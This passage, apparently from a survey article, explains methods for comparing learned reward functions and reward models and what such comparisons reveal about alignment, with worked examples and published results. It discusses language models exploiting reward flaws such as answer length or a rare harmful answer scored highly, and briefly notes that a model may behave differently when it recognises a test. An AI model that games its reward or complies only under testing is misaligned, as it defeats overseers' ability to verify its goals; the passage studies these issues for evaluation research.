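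The two rewards share the same features, so we can compare their weights, but we have to consider the weights on length and squared length together. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, length has a weight of 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, and squared length has a weight of 2.75 for adults and 0.88 for children. If we ignore the products with other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the adult score and 2.0 to the child score, even though the weight on length itself is larger for children. The child reward rises faster up to about 650 tokens, and the adult reward rises faster after that.

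When Wiliński and colleagues trained a language model on the two rewards and kept the rewards fixed, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then, a randomly chosen demonstration scored higher than a randomly chosen answer from the model only about 8% of the time. When they refitted the rewards during training, the average answer stayed near 648 tokens.

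Length helped distinguish demonstrations from the model's original answers, but it stopped helping once the model began to exploit it. Similarly, two reward models could agree on every answer a language model gives before training but disagree on its answers afterwards. The test answers should therefore include some from language models trained on each reward.

### Comparing activations

Most reward models don't have named features, so researchers have to look for features in the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. In a common design, the last step computes the reward as a weighted sum, r = w · h, where h is the list of the final layer's activations and w is a list of weights.

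Two networks can give identical scores with different activations. Suppose one network's score is h₁ + 2h₂. Another network gives the same scores if it swaps h₁ and h₂ along with their weights, or if it doubles h₂ and halves its weight. More generally, we can multiply the activations h by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights w to compensate. Comparing two networks neuron by neuron is therefore misleading, just as it is misleading to compare two reward functions number by number.

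Identical activations can also lead to opposite scores. In the toxicity experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a final linear layer. Two reward models made this way from the same language model have the same activations below that layer for every answer. If one has weights w and the other −w, they rank all answers in opposite orders.

Some similarity measures avoid the problem of matching neurons. In representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, researchers calculate the distance between a network's activations for every pair of answers, do the same for the other network, and correlate the two sets of distances. Reordering the neurons doesn't change these distances. The correlation shows whether the two networks group answers in the same way, but the grouping may mostly reflect topic, language or length. If activations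 vary equally in 100 independent directions and the score depends on only one, two networks can look almost identical while differing completely in that one. Two reward models built on the same language model start with the same weights, so they will probably look similar whatever preferences they learned.

### Probes and sparse features

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict something, such as whether a text is toxic. Mazeika and colleagues fitted probes to predict the utility of an outcome from a language model's activations as it reads a description of the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. They conclude that the models represent utilities internally.

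The probes show that utility can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model uses this information to choose. If most of the preferred outcomes are pleasant, a probe that detects pleasant descriptions will predict utility well. Mazeika and colleagues also report the highest test accuracy across each model's layers, which makes the probes look slightly better than they are. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher would have to change the activations along the probe's direction, leave everything else alone, and see whether the choices change as predicted.

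The same caution applies to the recovered toxicity rewards, which are themselves linear probes on a language model's activations before toxicity training. Their accuracy shows that the model could already represent the difference between toxic and non-toxic text. The larger model's rewards may therefore be more accurate only because it represents language better, not because its training goal was easier to recover.

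Probes from two networks can't be compared weight by weight, for the same reason that neurons can't. The researcher can apply both probes to the same texts and compare their outputs, but this is another comparison of scores.

Sparse features are an attempt to find out what a network represents without deciding in advance what to look for. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

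h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ is how strongly that direction is present. Most fᵢ are zero in any one answer. Researchers name a direction by looking at the texts in which it is strong. If the score is w · h, feature i contributes fᵢ × (w · dᵢ), so we can split a score into feature contributions and compare these between two reward models.

Comparing the models' internal features could reveal differences that don't show up in their scores on the test set. Suppose one model's score rises by 2 for each unit of politeness, and another's rises by 2 for each unit of length. If every answer in the test set has equal amounts of both, the two models give the same scores. On a short, polite answer with 1 unit of politeness and none of length, the first model gives 2 and the second gives 0.

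The contributions are only as reliable as the dictionary. The sum is an approximation, and the part it leaves out may affect the score. The feature names are people's guesses, and two features with the same name in different networks may respond to different texts. A researcher should at least train a second dictionary from a different random start and check whether the same features appear.

There is much less evidence about the internals of reward models than about their scores. Mazeika and colleagues' probes concern language models' own choices. Christian and colleagues infer inherited values from scores and probabilities, and they say that tools for studying the mechanisms inside networks are still needed to show how the values are passed on. Until that is shown, a proposed internal difference is best treated as a prediction to test on new answers. If one reward model seems to depend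 on politeness and another on length, the researcher can write answers that are short and polite, or long and rude, and see whether the two models' scores differ.

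## What a comparison can show about alignment

An AI system is aligned with a person if it reliably acts as that person intends. Measuring the distance between two objectives looks like a way to check this, and the argument has four premises:

1. We can write down what the person intends as an objective.
2. Her demonstrations or choices reveal this objective well enough to serve as a reference.
3. We can obtain the objective that the system pursues, or at least the reward that its developers use to train it.
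4. If the two objectives are close on the cases we test, the system will do little harm when it optimises its own.

If all four are true, a small distance is good evidence of alignment. Any of them can be false, but some uses of a comparison don't depend on all four.

### Can we write down what people intend?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that a reward or utility function can generally capture what a person values. One reason is that people can't always weigh their values against each other. Suppose a taxi driver can't choose between a night shift that pays well and a day shift that lets her see her children. If the two shifts were equally good for her, an extra £10 for the night shift would decide it, but she may well remain torn. No utility function fits this, because the extra £10 must raise the night shift's utility, so the two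 shifts can't have equal utility both with and without it.

A method based on noisy choice will return a utility function anyway. If the driver picks each shift half the time, the method assigns both the same utility, and her objective looks identical to that of a driver who doesn't care which one she works. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single number with an interval or with a separate number for each value. Comparing two people would then mean comparing sets of utility functions, as we do when demonstrations fit several candidates. But more data would not shrink these sets, because the driver herself has not settled the question.

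Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so a researcher has to decide which of a person's choices count. And a machine should not serve every preference. If a driver wants to overcharge tourists, a fare system whose objective is at distance 0 from hers will overcharge them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards.

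These objections weaken the claim that a small distance proves alignment more than they weaken the claim that a large one reveals a fault. The driver who is torn between shifts still has no doubt that a crash is worse than a late arrival, so a reward function that ranks the late arrival as worse is wrong on any account of her values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Value Alignment Verification* that when a person and a robot describe the world with different features, a weighted sum of features that only approximates the person's reward can still supply useful test questions.

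Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Getting home cheaply and quickly is probably such a task, but acting as someone's general assistant is not. Logical rules, such as "never charge more than the meter shows", may also express some of a role's standards, and we can compare these rules too.

### Using a person's behaviour as the reference

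Any reference depends on a behavioural model, and the usual models miss systematic errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several, including loss aversion, sensitivity to the wording of a choice, and misjudging very high and very low probabilities. A researcher can add known biases to the model one by one, but this leaves out any that psychologists have not yet found.

A single bias can make a correct reward function look wrong. Suppose the toll road costs a driver 5, the back road costs 3.8 on a dry day, and a flooded trip costs her 60. Floods happen on one day in a hundred, so the back road costs 4.36 on average and is the better choice. But she believes the chance is 5%, which would make the average 6.61, so she always takes the toll road. A researcher who assumes she knows the odds must infer that a flooded trip costs her more than 123. A machine with the correct cost of 60 will then differ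 from the reference, and retraining it to match would copy her mistake.

### The training reward and the goal that training produces

Developers can inspect the reward they use for training by running it on any case they like, but the trained system may pursue a different goal. Suppose developers train a navigation system with a reward of −1 per minute, in a city where the toll road is always the fastest way home. A system that has learned to save time and one that has learned to take toll roads will behave identically and earn the same reward. When roadworks block the toll road, only the first will change its route.

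The training reward is at distance 0 from the objective of a driver who wants to get home quickly, but this doesn't show which of the two systems the developers have. To find out, they have to treat the system as the demonstrator and infer its goal from its behaviour. This is in some ways easier than with a person, because they can run copies of the system thousands of times in simulated cities whose transition probabilities they know exactly, and they can block the toll road on purpose. Varying the environment like this narrows the set of candidate objectives.

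It is harder in other ways, because a behavioural model designed for people may not suit a neural network, and the network may not pursue any stable objective. The network may also behave differently when it can recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that, in this case, good behaviour in a finite number of tests identifies only a class of policies that comply during testing, not the goal behind them.

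Comparing the training reward with a person's objective can show whether the developers specified the right objective. Checking whether the system learned that objective requires comparing the person's objective with the goal inferred from the system's behaviour.

### Low error before optimisation, high regret after it

Suppose a language model answers a single prompt. Half of its ordinary answers have a true score of 1 and half have −1, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. One answer in a million is harmful and has a true score of −1, but the reward model scores it 20.

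On the language model's own answers, the reward model has an average error of 0.00002 and a Pearson distance of about 0.01 from the true scores. Researchers who checked 100,000 answers at random would miss the harmful one about 90% of the time. But training weights each answer by exp(β × score), where a larger β means stronger optimisation.

| β | Share of harmful answers after training | Average true score | Average true score if trained on the true reward |
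|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 49% | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 99.7% | −0.99 | 0.76 |

Training on the flawed reward works almost as well as training on the true one when β is 0.5, but when β is 1, nearly every answer is the harmful one. The reward model and its distance from the true reward are the same in every row.

A low average error guarantees low regret when neither the answer the system gives nor the truly best answer is too rare in the training data. Let ε be the average size of the error over the training answers. If an answer makes up a share p of them, its error is at most ε/p, because a larger error would by itself push the average above ε. If the system always gives the highest-scoring answer, its loss compared with the truly best answer is at most the sum of the errors on the two. This sum is at most ε/p, where p is now the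 share of the rarer answer.

The guarantee is useful only if the answers the optimised system will give are reasonably common in the data. In the example, ε/p is 21, although no answer can lose more than 2. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 for answers this rare, the average error would have to be below one ten-millionth.

The regret bound Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC has the same weakness. Its constant K must be large enough to cover every transition an optimal policy makes. Here K is a million, which puts the bound above 160,000. Mirage, the reward function with a hidden fault behind a wall, is a multi-step version of this problem.

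Developers can reduce the danger by keeping β small, so that the system stays close to behaviour they have already checked. They can also sample answers from the system after training, when the harmful answer is no longer rare, then correct the reward model and train again. In both cases, developers treat a small distance as valid only for a particular amount of optimisation.

### Scoring a learned reward against a known one

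The premises about people matter least in a benchmark where the researcher wrote the true reward. The distance between the learned reward and the true one then measures how well the learning method recovers the true reward, but it is not evidence about any system in use.

When no one has written a reward function, benchmark designers can use a proxy, as Gleave and colleagues suggest. Any errors in the proxy then count as correct, so a method that reproduces them will score better than one that avoids them.

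The calculation can also go wrong when the true reward is known. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues compared a true reward with a shaped copy, which should give a STARC distance of 0. They report 1.32 in DoorKey, a grid task in which an agent must find a key and open a door, and 0.67 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In DoorKey, even a constant reward was not much further from the true one, at 1.60. They count this against STARC, but the error probably comes from how they estimated the distance, as with the equivalent reward in Reacher.

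### Checking a reward against human rankings

Outside benchmarks, a person can often rank several courses of events without being able to write down a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings in a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For each pair that the person has ranked, the researcher checks which course of events has the higher return under the candidate reward. If P pairs come out in the same order and Q in the opposite order, the coefficient is

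(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function and Y those that tie only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means that the two agree on every pair, and −1 that they disagree on every pair.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that gets 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. They would agree with the reward function on the other five of the six pairs that these four options form, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

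Two reward functions can match a person's ranking exactly and still lead to different behavior. Any crash penalty above 90 puts the gamble below staying parked and raises the coefficient to 1, whether the penalty is 100 or 10,000. But if the chance of a crash falls to 1%, driving is worth 8.9 with the smaller penalty and −90.1 with the larger one, so the first car would set off and the second would stay parked.

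Scaling a reward function doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does shaping if the two trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The coefficient can also compare two reward functions directly if one takes the place of the person. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a sample from one narrow region can miss faults elsewhere, so they recommend sampling varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the small grid world where they tested this, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

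Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning then chose between pairs of reward functions for this grid world. Participants picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people use a good ranking, but it does not show that real experts supply one.

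A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), had 11 practitioners set the rewards themselves. They chose eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, guided by one person's choices between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six participants who saw the coefficient and 20% of the time for the five who did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The mean and standard error for the group of five are exactly what we would see if one participant's agents had always landed on the pad and the other four participants' agents never had.

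Participants changed their weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training loss. The loss for each pair is 1 − tanh(α × lead), where the lead is the preferred trajectory's return minus the other's, and the total loss is the average over all pairs. Unlike the usual loss for preference data, this loss levels off when the model gets a pair badly wrong, so a few mistaken labels have little influence.

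The results were mixed. In the lunar lander, success was 70% with the new loss and 50% with the usual one, but the difference was not significant. The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the average best lap fell from 277.7 to 270.7 seconds. The new loss gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, while the usual loss gave it 0.5 because pairs the model couldn't fit kept pulling the weight down.

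Ignoring pairs that don't fit helps when they are errors, but a person's few exceptions may be what she cares about most, such as the rare cases where she prefers a slow trip because the fast one nearly hit a cyclist. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, with error-free data and a very large α, the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that agree with every recorded preference. Crash penalties of 100 and 10,000 are then equally good solutions. Developers who train a reward to maximise the coefficient on some pairs also need new pairs to check it.

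### A finer ranking

Wang and colleagues object that pairwise comparisons often can't distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one. Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, builds a longer ranking from the same kind of data.

1. From the trajectories that people preferred, estimate how good each action is for an expert.
2. Train a policy to imitate the trajectories that people rejected.
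3. Shift this policy towards the expert's in small steps, making good actions more likely each time. In theory, each new policy is better than the last.
4. Calculate the return of each policy under the candidate reward, and correlate the resulting order with the order in which the policies appeared.

The researchers tested both coefficients on five rewards they had designed to range from good to bad. The flawed rewards added a bonus for an unrelated second goal.

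| Reward | DoorKey: pairwise | DoorKey: new | HalfCheetah: pairwise | HalfCheetah: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The pairwise coefficient gives a perfect score to rewards that would mislead an agent, and the new one separates them. But the comparison put the pairwise coefficient at a disadvantage. All the trajectories came from two policies, one fully trained and one of medium quality, so every pair matched a good run with a clearly worse one. Muslimani and colleagues had recommended more varied samples for this reason.

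The new method also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that one optimal expert produced all the preferred trajectories, and no person has confirmed the order of the intermediate policies. With little data, its estimates of each action's value may be poor, and the later policies may not improve at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a high score is evidence for a reward only within the region the trajectories cover.

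### A test with a few questions

Checking whether a system is aligned can take much less information than recovering its whole objective. Brown and colleagues compare such a check to a driving test that a person could give to any machine. They call a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function, and ε-aligned if, from every state, it loses at most ε compared with the best policy. They aim to find the shortest test that passes aligned robots and fails the others, within chosen error rates.

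Their main result assumes that the robot chooses optimally for some reward function, and that this function and the person's are both weighted sums of the same known features. For example, suppose the person is a driver who thinks avoiding a toll is worth two extra minutes, and she faces three junctions. Her best action at each junction gives one inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy.

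- At the first, the toll road saves 1 minute. She takes the free road, so an aligned robot must value a toll at more than 1 minute.
- At the second, it saves 3 minutes. She pays, so the robot must value a toll at less than 3 minutes.
- At the third, it saves 10 minutes. She pays again, but any robot that passed the second question will pass this one, so the test can leave it out.

Two questions are therefore enough, and would also be enough for a hundred junctions if the other 98 set no tighter limit. The zero reward fails because the robot must strictly prefer the right answer each time.

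A robot that values a toll at 2.9 minutes passes this test. If a new junction opens where the toll road saves 2.5 minutes, the driver will pay and the robot won't. Passing the test shows that the robot and the driver have the same best choices in one environment, which is weaker than having the same objective. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can verify ε-alignment across every environment with the same states and reward function, but the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete optimal policy in each.

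A tester who can only watch what a robot does cannot verify its alignment exactly, because a robot that took the right action once may choose differently next time. For exact verification, the tester has to ask the robot which of two trajectories it prefers, or read its rewards directly. Asking works only if the answers reflect the objective the robot acts on. That is uncertain for language models, because their open-ended choices only partly matched the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured.

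In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from the preferences of a simulated person. The best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only 6 of the 100 preferences collected. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%. This may mean that real preferences don't fit the assumptions that make such short tests possible, though the pilot can't show which assumption failed.

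### When independently learned rewards agree

A researcher who has several learned rewards and nothing reliable to compare them with can still follow Gleave and colleagues' suggestion to trust larger groups of similar rewards more. They add that researchers could study one member of a group with interpretability tools, and that the regret bound would give some guarantee about the others, though a weak one unless the rewards were extremely close.

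Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose three methods err independently, each has a 60% chance of finding the right reward, and any two that are wrong pick the same wrong reward one time in ten. If all three agree, there is a 99.7% chance that they are right. Now suppose there is a 30% chance of a shared flaw that makes every method pick the same wrong reward, while each method still has a 60% chance of being right overall. If all three agree, the chance that they are right is still only about 60%. If ten such methods agree, it falls to 33%, because so much agreement is more likely to come from the shared flaw than from ten separate successes.

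Shared flaws are easy to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that IRL, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model) all assume that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Reward models built on the same language model can also inherit the same bias, as the lasting difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models suggests.

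Gaps in the data have the same effect. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns from a driver who stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own. Four reward functions fit the data: one ignores dogs, one rewards stopping for pedestrians with dogs, one for pedestrians or dogs, and one for any object, including leaves and plastic bags. The driver intends the third. Methods that favour the reward with the fewest features may all ignore dogs, and adding more methods of this kind will only increase the number that agree.

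Disagreement between the candidates is more useful here. They differ on whether to stop for a lone dog and for a plastic bag, so a researcher can ask the driver about both. If she would stop for the dog but not for the bag, only the third candidate is left. This works only if the right candidate is on the list, so the researcher should look for rewards that fit the data but differ from the main group.

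Mahmud and colleagues use explanations for the same purpose. Their system explains its reward in a chosen situation by giving the influence of each feature. For a person walking a dog, a low influence for "dog" would reveal the problem even if nobody thought to ask about a dog on its own. If the driver rejects the explanation, the system offers explanations from other rewards that fit the data, and she picks the one closest to what she meant. She still has to notice that the dog should have counted for more.
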